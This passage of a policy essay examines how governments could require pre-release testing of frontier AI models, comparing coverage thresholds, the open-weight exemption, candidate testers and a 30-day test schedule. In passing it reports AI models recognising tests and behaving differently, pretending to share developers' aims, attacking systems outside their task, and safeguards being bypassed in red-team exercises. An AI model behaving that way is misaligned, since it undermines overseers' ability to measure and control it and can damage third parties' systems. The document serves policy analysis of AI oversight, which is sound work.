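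A practical advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts and book testers in time. But it is a poor measure of danger because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, and the new model's total doesn't include the operations used to train the stronger one. When Anthropic endorsed California's law, it called the threshold of 10^26 operations an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it.

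A fixed threshold therefore becomes less accurate over time. As computing gets cheaper, it covers more models that are no longer exceptional, while efficient models with dangerous abilities can stay below it. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to adjust its threshold when technology changes, but raising it would only exclude the unexceptional models and would still miss the efficient, dangerous ones.

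### The developer's revenue and spending

Some advocates would rather regulate the company than the model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), sent to President Trump in May, proposed covering developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the previous 12 months. It would also cover frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue. Affiliated companies would count together, so a developer could not avoid coverage by splitting itself up.

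The group's reason is that an AI system's abilities now depend on more than the model. A company can connect several models to search tools and other software, or give them more computing power while they work, and get much better results from the same weights. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made this argument earlier in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) and also warned that thresholds based on a model's characteristics could quickly go out of date.

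Financial thresholds spare small companies from testing, including any that build a dangerous model. A start-up may have no revenue when it releases its first model, and American officials would struggle to check the accounts of a private foreign laboratory. Without a separate threshold for the model itself, the rule would also cover all of a rich company's models, even the smallest and safest.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has since added such a minimum. Its blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, covers only developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have also spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The group calls compute an imperfect proxy and wants the regulator, with CAISI's help, to move to a definition based on capability.

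Anthropic (2026) also combined the two kinds of threshold in the policy framework it published in June, before its draft bill circulated in Congress. The framework would cover developers that build models needing more than 10^25 operations to train, provided that their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research and development budget exceeds $1 billion. Anthropic expects a capability threshold may make sense later, as the computing needed to train a dangerous model falls.

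The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast. The earnings threshold would not work for a test before release, because a new system has no earnings from the previous year. This matters less for the Act itself, which is about shutting systems down.

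### Reach after release

A threshold based on users has a similar timing problem. A draft statute by Ball includes a threshold of 25 million American users a month, averaged over the previous 12 months and added up across a developer's similar products. A large company would already meet it when launching its next chatbot, but a newcomer would not.

The number of users is a sensible measure for harms that grow with the audience, such as bad medical advice, but not for biological weapons, where a single capable user could be enough. Ball's definition counts only people who log in to the developer's own system or send it requests, so it would also miss everyone who runs a downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

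### Measured capability

Capability is the criterion closest to what worries legislators, but a model has to be tested to find out whether the law requires a test. In practice, many models would take a short screening test, and the few that do well on it would get a full evaluation. Similarly, the White House's June order lets developers ask officials whether an unfinished model meets the classified cyber threshold. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* reports that Senator Warner's bill also defines covered models by capability and includes systems that combine several models. According to Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory national rules based on capability.

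Developers also cannot tell in advance where the federal threshold lies. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency that relays American press accounts, describes the review as covering closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber abilities. It cites the Wall Street Journal's warning that companies and officials may interpret that phrase differently. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably qualify, but a company just behind them would have to ask whether its models did.

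Members of the Senate have objected to this uncertainty. In August, they asked the administration to explain within 30 days what public process and standards it uses to decide whether a model poses a risk, in the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). The next month, civil society groups pressed for the framework's release in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), warning that a lack of accountability would damage public trust. In its blueprint, Americans for Responsible Innovation also claims that the administration regularly blocks releases based on unspecified criteria. If so, the secret threshold already affects which products reach the market.

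Officials could publish the standard but keep the test secret. They might announce, for example, that the review covers any model that can take over a simulated company network starting without login details, but not reveal the network's design. Developers could then predict whether a model would be covered but could not train it on the test.

The EU's combination of a compute threshold and evidence about capability is probably the best available starting point. The threshold identifies most candidates early, and the evidence can correct mistakes above and below it. But this depends on the Commission learning about capable models below 10^25 FLOP, whose developers have no duty to announce them.

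### Three models under eight rules

Suppose a foreign laboratory publishes the weights of the model described above, which took 1.8 × 10^25 operations to train. The laboratory spent $60 million on training compute over the year and $400 million on AI research in total. It earned $300 million from AI, and its own app has 2 million American users. One person then fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens, which takes about 6 × 10^19 operations. A large American company is also preparing to release a closed model that took 3 × 10^26 operations and $400 million to train. The company earns several billion dollars a year from AI and has 100 million American users.

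All these figures are invented. The table shows which models each rule would cover, assuming all three are available in Europe and the United States. Some of the rules impose duties other than testing.

| Rule | Threshold | Foreign open-weight model | One person's fine-tune | Large US closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations, or designation | Yes | No | Yes |
| California, New York and Illinois | Over 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | No | No | Yes, with the heavier duties |
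| Americans for Responsible Innovation, May letter | $100 million a year on training compute, or $500 million AI revenue | No | No | Yes |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, blueprint | 10^26 operations and $100 million a year on training | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, June framework | Over 10^25 operations, and either over $500 million AI revenue or over $1 billion on research | No | No | Yes |
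| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million in compute, and $500 million earned from the system in the prior year | No | No | Probably not at launch |
| Ball's draft | 25 million monthly American users | No | No | Yes, through existing products |
| June order, with the August exemption | Classified cyber benchmark; closed models only | No | No | If it meets the benchmark |

Only the EU's rule covers the foreign model. If the laboratory had earned $600 million, the May letter and Anthropic's framework would cover the model too, but the state laws and the blueprint still would not, because it used too little compute. If the foreign model were also as good at breaking into networks as the American one, the only American threshold in the table that could detect this would be the classified benchmark, which the government does not apply to open-weight models.

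### When a modified model counts as new

None of the rules covers the fine-tune, and there are too many such models to test most of them. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. One tester spending a day on each would need about 415 years.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than one third of the compute that trained the original. Even then, they must document only the changes and the new training data. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the AI Act means.

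In the example, one third of the original compute is 6 × 10^24 operations, or 100,000 times what the fine-tuner used. She would have to train the model on about 10 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a modifier who can't find out or estimate the original compute instead uses a threshold of one third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, or one third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

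The one-third rule does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the developer's own later training, including fine-tuning, always remains part of the same model, so its duties continue through every update. A legislature that copied this definition would need a separate rule for retesting. Otherwise, a developer could test a model once and then make it far more capable without testing it again. MeriTalk reports that the American AI Security Act would repeat its review after substantial changes. Illinois requires a transparency report before a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

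"Substantially modified" is vaguer than the one-third limit, but it can include changes that use too little compute to come near that European limit, such as removing a model's refusals or merging two models, which may need no further training. In many of these cases the original already had the dangerous ability, so a thorough test of the original with its refusals removed would also cover the derivative. A fine-tune that adds an ability, for instance by training on specialised data about viruses, is harder to deal with. A law could keep the one-third limit for ordinary changes and add a duty for anyone who knowingly trains a model on hazardous material.

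Illinois's compute threshold could cover hobbyists by accident. The threshold is 10^26 operations, counting the original training and all later fine-tuning, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Under that wording, a small fine-tune of a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations would itself be a frontier model. A hobbyist would still avoid the heavier duties because of the revenue condition. Drafters can avoid the problem by counting only the compute each developer used.

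### The exemption for open weights

On 4 August, White House officials told leading AI companies that the government's review would exclude open-weight models. Press accounts of the closed meeting differ on which countries' models are exempt. *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, describes an exemption for Chinese models, while *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes one for American models. Both would be right if officials exempted all open-weight models. Xinhua adds that the government might review exempt models later if there were a breakthrough in their capabilities, although by then people could already have downloaded the weights.

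MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls the review voluntary in name only, so an exemption from it would have a practical effect. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association against possible restrictions on Chinese open models.

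The companies that defended open-weight models in the July industry letter acknowledged that the models carry "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to respond with a ban, CBS News reports. They argued that openness lets more people find and fix vulnerabilities. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also says that open-weight models strengthen AI's security and long-term development. Nvidia has a financial interest in this view because it sells chips to people who run their own models and is buying the main hub that distributes them.

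The Cato Institute worries more about the government favouring one kind of model over another. It argues that open models are cheaper and easier to adapt, increase competition, and make it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information. It also cites a January 2026 study that found open models reach more than 90% of closed models' performance. That figure supports Cato's claim that open models are useful, but it weakens the case for exempting them from testing, because an open model that nearly matches a closed one probably has most of its dangerous abilities too.

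These are good arguments against banning open weights, but much weaker ones against testing them for 30 days. A better argument for the exemption is that the burden would fall unevenly. A review costs a small laboratory proportionally more than a large one, and a Chinese laboratory could ignore an American request. Developers might then use Chinese models even more. According to the Manhattan Institute, Chinese models already accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones.

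MacCarthy replies that publishing a model's weights doesn't change whether it needs testing. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, which would exempt that model from the review. Dario Amodei has also called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models, The Straits Times reports. His company, Anthropic, competes with open-weight developers, so it too has a commercial interest.

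The shrinking gap between open and closed models supports MacCarthy and Amodei. According to the Manhattan Institute, AISI found that the best open Chinese models trail the leading closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. If the government found a dangerous hacking ability in a closed model in January, an open-weight model with a similar ability could appear between May and August without any review.

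A common objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. Capability evaluations avoid this problem because they don't rely on safeguards. MacCarthy gives a weaker reply, that fine-tuning and distillation can defeat the safeguards of closed models too. But the developer of a closed model can refuse fine-tuning requests and ban accounts that try to copy the model.

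Critics also doubt that a government could enforce a ban on a model that failed its test. Tony Peng, a reporter whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that a ban would stop legitimate American users while bad actors downloaded the weights abroad. MacCarthy responds that most people get these models from hubs and cloud companies that American law can reach. He is probably right about ordinary businesses, but a skilled criminal group needs only one copy. He concedes that servers abroad are a gap in enforcement and proposes cooperating with China, using access to the American market as leverage.

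Cooperation with China might be easier if the United States had leading open models of its own. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that China could otherwise see a joint standard as a pretext for holding back Chinese industry. Hedlin opposes a ban on open weights but thinks they will probably need different safety rules.

On balance, the exemption uses the wrong criterion. A capability threshold would already spare most small developers, because few of their models would reach it. Exempting models based on how they are released leaves out the ones whose mistakes are hardest to correct.

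Other proposals would make publication depend on test results. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends several tiers of openness, with decisions based on demonstrated safety and the risks of the particular context. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving the leading American laboratories the protection from antitrust law that they want so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight versions on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

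The institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow. The models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models and safe enough to publish, without giving away the laboratories' valuable secrets. The plan needs no licensing system, because companies would accept the tests in exchange for antitrust protection. But companies that didn't want the protection, such as a Chinese laboratory or an American start-up, could still publish without a test. A fixed schedule would also put pressure on the evaluators, since a failed test could make a laboratory miss a promised release.

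## Deciding who runs the tests

After legislators decide which models need testing, they have to choose who will test them. No existing body has everything a good tester needs: staff who can bring out a model's dangerous abilities, access to both the developer's and the government's secrets, enough people to finish before the launch, and the freedom to report unfavorable results.

The table compares five possible testers. The entries are rough, since nobody has yet run most of these arrangements at the scale a compulsory test would need.

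| Tester | Expertise | Access to secrets | Independence | Capacity | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards institute (CAISI) | High, in a small team | Unreleased models, if developers agree | Public money, but exposed to White House pressure | $10 million to $15 million a year | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Intelligence agency (NSA) | High in cyber, unproven in biology | Classified intelligence, and models that developers share | Separate from industry, but hard for outsiders to check | Not public | Up to 30 days under the June order |
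| Independent verification organizations | Varies | Whatever a contract or statute gives them | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Small today | Unproven |
| Evaluators embedded in the developer | High | Close to an employee's | Depends on the contract | Six people at Anthropic | Can spot problems during training |
| The developer, under audit | Highest | All its own secrets, few of the government's | Lowest | Largest | Fastest |

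### CAISI's record

OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with CAISI since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, and a spokesperson said the two older partnerships were continuing on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That is between one and two a month since its creation in 2023, though the count does not measure how thorough each evaluation was. Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards so that CAISI can look for national security risks, according to Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*.

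Meta was not among the five companies, though Tom's Hardware described them as every major frontier developer in the United States. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no permanent basis in law, so an administration could probably close it without asking Congress.

In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and had given up his Anthropic equity and moved across the country to take the job. The Washington Post reported that officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Most people who know frontier models well have worked for a company that builds them, so a government that rules out such people will struggle to find experts.

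Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November CAISI still had no permanent head, and the director of NIST was filling in, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Two former officials also told the AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

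Published assessments would help outsiders judge which side is right, but in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing them, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June, so the halt was either not immediate or not complete. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

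CAISI's findings seem to have had little influence even inside the government. Transformer reports that CAISI apparently tested an Anthropic model days before export controls took it offline, and that Fall received a briefing on what the model could do. But the decision to impose the controls came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Compulsory testing would give CAISI more models to examine, but officials could keep ignoring the results unless the law also specified what they must do with them.

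### The comparison with Britain

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of the UK's AISI, according to the Associated Press. Transformer puts CAISI's funding for this year at about $15 million by including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. By that figure, AISI has almost six times as much money as CAISI, and it has more than three times the staff. Both budget comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

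The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would give CAISI a legal basis and raise its funding to $20 million, roughly a quarter of the British figure. House budget rules prevented its supporters from asking for more. The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would have authorised $100 million.

AISI has no power to regulate developers either. Yet Transformer reports that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. The comparison may be unfair to CAISI, which could have reported classified findings that developers cannot publish. Still, AISI's record suggests that a well-funded institute can be useful without legal powers, as long as developers keep giving it access.

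The two institutes have agreed to share research and testing, but American policy could make this harder. The June order puts the US review before any sharing with "other trusted partners", whom Breaking Defense describes as private companies, so it is unclear when AISI would get access. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for the list of partners who get their most capable cyber models. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily.

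If the US government insisted on testing first, AISI could lose most of its testing time. If a developer gave US agencies the full 30 days and launched on day 31, AISI would not see the model until launch day, unless the two institutes worked in parallel. American officials have a fair reason to want to test first, because a new model might be able to break into their own networks. But testing in strict order would put the smaller institute first and leave the larger one with whatever time remained.

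Testing second would matter less if the first tester shared what it learned. But the White House shares its testing framework only with participating companies, and allies have had to guess how it works, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). AISI still has some access, since it could hardly have tested two OpenAI models with their safeguards off, as it did for its December results, without OpenAI's help.

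### Testing by an intelligence agency

The NSA has knowledge that no private tester has, such as how hostile states break into networks, but its secrecy towards the companies it tests is a disadvantage. Officials tell a developer how its model did on the classified benchmark only "as appropriate". Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, as objecting that a company that declines the programme still cannot refuse the label.

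The secrecy also makes models less safe, because a developer that never learns which attack its model carried out can't train the model to refuse it or set a filter to catch it. The NSA could often name the type of attack without revealing the details of the test. The NSA's own work includes breaking into foreign networks, so it might have a use for the abilities it is supposed to flag. Developers would therefore want a written limit on what it may do with their models.

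The order left the division of work unsettled. Gizmodo reports that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that in August the White House was still deciding what NIST and CISA would do. If both NIST and the NSA run cyber tests, a developer may have to prepare the same model twice.

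### Accrediting and paying private verifiers

Several bills would assign testing to independent verification organizations. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on one such framework, suggested that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. The case for private verifiers gets stronger as more models cross the legal thresholds.

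A government that relies on private verifiers must first decide which ones to trust. Anthropic's draft bill would have them register with the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The Great American AI Act would have had CAISI license and oversee them. Every frontier developer would have needed a licensed auditor but could have ignored the auditor's recommendations.

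A register keeps out incompetent verifiers only if they must pass a demanding test to join it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise first among the qualities evaluators should have, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. It lists independence next and says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially.

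Existing evaluators would find this second condition hard to meet. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, receives computing credits from the laboratories it works with. The credits are not a salary, and METR needs computing power to run its tests, but a developer that can withdraw them has some influence over it. Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluation work. If that work goes ahead and Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, Nvidia, which sells chips, will own a company that evaluates one of the industry's biggest users of computing power.

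Evaluators have a more obvious conflict of interest when developers pay them directly. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic's draft would allow these payments as long as they did not depend on the results. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes the condition more broadly, saying that payment must not affect the evaluator's independence.

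The narrower rule would prevent bonuses for favourable reports, but a verifier could still fear losing a client. Suppose a verifier earns $2 million a year from each of three developers. It finds a serious fault in one developer's model, and that developer pays in full but hires someone else the next year. The verifier loses a third of its income, although no payment depended on a result. The other two developers and rival verifiers can see what happened.

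The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse to break this link. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, oversee them, and assign one to each audit. Developers that joined would pay a fee to fund the system. The verifier in the example could then report the fault without losing its next job, because the developer would no longer choose the auditor.

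The Federation argues that Supreme Court rulings have left federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence, and that accredited private auditors could supply some of the neutrality the agencies have lost. But the clearinghouse would also be federal, so an administration that can remove CAISI's director could pressure whoever assigns the auditors. Drafters could reduce this risk by having the clearinghouse choose auditors at random from the accredited firms with the right skills.

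Because the fee is optional, a developer that disliked the system could also stay out of it. A law that required testing could make the fee compulsory. Five developers paying $4 million each would raise $20 million, the same amount the AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI.

### Evaluators inside the company

A tester who receives a finished model shortly before launch can't see what the company did with earlier versions. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version could not have caught the July breach of Hugging Face, which arose much earlier. It adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model by its own staff. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo was seeking work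 as an embedded evaluator, but the origin of the July breach supports its main point.

In September Dario Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators in Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR. The team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

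The right to publish may matter more than the laptops. Anthropic can't block METR's reports and can ask for cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR can tell readers what kind of material was cut and whether it agrees. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that carries out narrow reviews, needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

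Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He predicts in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. The comparison also fails because METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank can't ask its inspectors to leave.

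OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but finds that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

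Employees also need to feel safe talking to evaluators. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three people who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and an evaluator who hears only from approved staff will miss what the others know. Anthropic's draft bill would protect whistleblowers, and Congress could extend such protection to conversations with an accredited evaluator.

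A statute could replace the invitation with a requirement. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, though its sponsors are still asking for comments. Representative Maloy promised only "an outside set of eyes" in the 19 November announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. The FRONTIER Act would also embed outside evaluators, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

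Government evaluators would not depend on the company for their pay, but Congress would have to fund them. Placing six evaluators at each of the five developers that had agreements with CAISI in May would require 30 people. If each cost $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, an invented figure, the total would be $9 million, nearly all of CAISI's regular budget.

Compulsory access also raises a constitutional question, because the Fourth Amendment limits government searches. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, on Anthropic's draft. Bullock thinks it gives auditors better access to information than the original FRONTIER Act and keeps them in place continuously, but he also sees Fourth Amendment problems in its access clause. Drafters could reduce the risk by listing the records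 an evaluator may see and requiring a court order for anything else.

### The developer's own tests, under audit

Developers will keep running most tests whatever the law requires. According to Hatheway, private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector. A developer can have the people who know a new version best test it on the day training ends. An auditor would then check that the tests were run, that the published scores match the records, and that the company followed its own rules.

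Auditing a company's tests costs far less than repeating them all, but a badly designed test can pass an audit if the company carried it out as planned. An auditor could guard against this by rerunning a few tests with its own methods. It would then need the model and enough computing power as well as the paperwork.

The White House has chosen an approach of this kind. In its one-page September accord, it asks companies to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, and an independent external auditor, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 3 December, officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates. The companies agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They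 will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January date, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports.

The accord remains nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). CNA's account mentions no qualifications for the auditor and no penalty for missing the date. Four weeks is too short to complete an audit, so on 31 December the public will learn at most which auditor each company has hired. OpenAI already says its November agreements fulfill its commitments under the accord. If the White House accepts this, a company could meet the deadline with an auditor who can't read internal messages.

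An auditor also needs someone to act on its findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", Broadband Breakfast reports. She also co-wrote a paper warning that the industry could capture its auditors and that audit rules could protect large companies from smaller competitors.

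### Can outsiders replace the government?

According to MeriTalk, Representative Gottheimer objects that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances for the job. He is largely right today, because a team of six can't test every model from a large developer, and a verifier without clearances can't use classified intelligence to design its tests.

But the government could change both facts. It already gives security clearances to employees of private defence contractors, and could give them to some verifiers. Capacity depends on money, which CAISI is also short of. And the NSA would probably have to borrow or hire specialists for the chemical, biological and radiological tests in Gottheimer's bill.

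Much of the testing requires no secret information. Mindgard, for example, got past Kimi 2.6's safeguards without any. Congress could require that only cleared government staff run tests that draw on secret attack methods or weapons knowledge, and let accredited verifiers run the rest. This would free the NSA and CAISI for the work only they can do, but it would be safe only if someone other than the developer chose and paid the verifiers.

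## Testing a model before its release

The June order gives federal agencies up to 30 days with a covered model, but the government keeps what they do in that time confidential. CBS News reports that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and that Sam Altman called the process "productive". AISI, NIST and several developers have published enough about their own testing to show how an agency could schedule the 30 days, though the dates in this schedule are invented.

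| Days | Work | Main decision |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | Agree on access, build the test environment and try to break out of it | Safeguards on or off, and whether to allow any internet connection |
| 1–3 | Fix the model version | Which parts the developer may still change |
| 4–9 | Elicitation | How much computing each attempt may use |
| 8–20 | Run the cyber and biology tests | How many attempts to make |
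| 12–26 | Check transcripts and repeat faulty runs | What counts as cheating |
| 27–30 | Report | Who sees which findings |

The test environment has to be ready before the developer hands over the model, or building it will use up much of the window. The runs themselves can be quick. At 15.4 hours each, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy network, ten runs in sequence would take more than six days, while ten at once could finish in about one. But the testers would then have to keep the agents apart, which OpenAI failed to do in July. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line.)

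### Access with and without safeguards

An agency needs access to a model with its safeguards off to evaluate the model's capabilities, and with them on to evaluate the safeguards.

Switching off a model's safeguards for testing takes more than one step. The developer can disable the filters that screen requests and answers, because they run outside the model. But the model's tendency to refuse is trained into its weights, so the developer also has to supply a version fine-tuned to comply. An evaluator without that version may record refusals as failures and underestimate what the model can do.

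Tests without safeguards can also exaggerate how badly the finished product would behave. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI measured how often its models attacked systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by more than 99% when the models ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial coding product. The company has an interest in that finding, and it doesn't apply to research settings, where models often run without those protections.

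| What the evaluator lacks | What it can't find out |
|---|---|
| A version without refusals | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether the model recognised the test or planned to cheat |
| Permission to fine-tune | Whether a little training would bring out an ability |
| Information about the training data | Whether the model had already seen the test questions |
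| The weights on government machines | How the model does on classified tasks that the developer must not see |

Developers guard their models' written reasoning because competitors could learn from it. When OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the July breach, it gave them more than a thousand full transcripts but let them publish only 30 verbatim extracts of the models' reasoning. Copying the weights to government machines carries a bigger risk because it gives thieves a second place to steal them from. A sealed computer on the developer's premises, with government staff controlling its logs, would avoid the second copy and keep classified questions off the developer's ordinary servers.

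### Fixing the version and bringing out its abilities

Developers often keep changing a model until launch, so testers need a record of exactly what they examined. They can take a digital fingerprint of the weights, which is a short code that changes if any weight changes. They can also list the instructions, filters and tools supplied with the weights.

In six hours, AISI researchers developed a method that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had identified, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, so the model was released without AISI confirming that the fixes worked. An agency could reduce this risk by reserving a day of the testing period to repeat the most important tests on the launch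 version.

The next step is elicitation, in which testers try different prompts, give the model better tools, and let it work for longer. AISI has found that raising the compute limit changes both the measured capability and how fast the best models appear to improve. In one set of tests, AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its older tasks and up to 50 million on harder ones. Testers can check whether they have allowed enough by repeating a task with several token limits. If the success rate is still rising at the highest limit, they should report the score as a minimum.

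Testers can often afford more computing. The median cost of running GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy was $168, so 100 attempts at that price would cost $16,800. For a task of that size, people who know how to get the best results from a new model are likely to be scarcer than computing.

### A simulated network attack

A cyber evaluation usually starts with narrow tasks. AISI uses 95 of them at four levels of difficulty, in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in websites, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In each task, the model has to find a "flag", a hidden string of characters that it should be able to reach only by breaking in. A program checks the model's answer against the correct string. On average, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4.

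These tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to combine many. So AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers and services with security flaws. Its experts arrange the flaws so that exploiting one opens the way to the next. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The agent starts with access to one part of the network, and has to survey the network, gain further access and move from machine to machine until it reaches the protected data.

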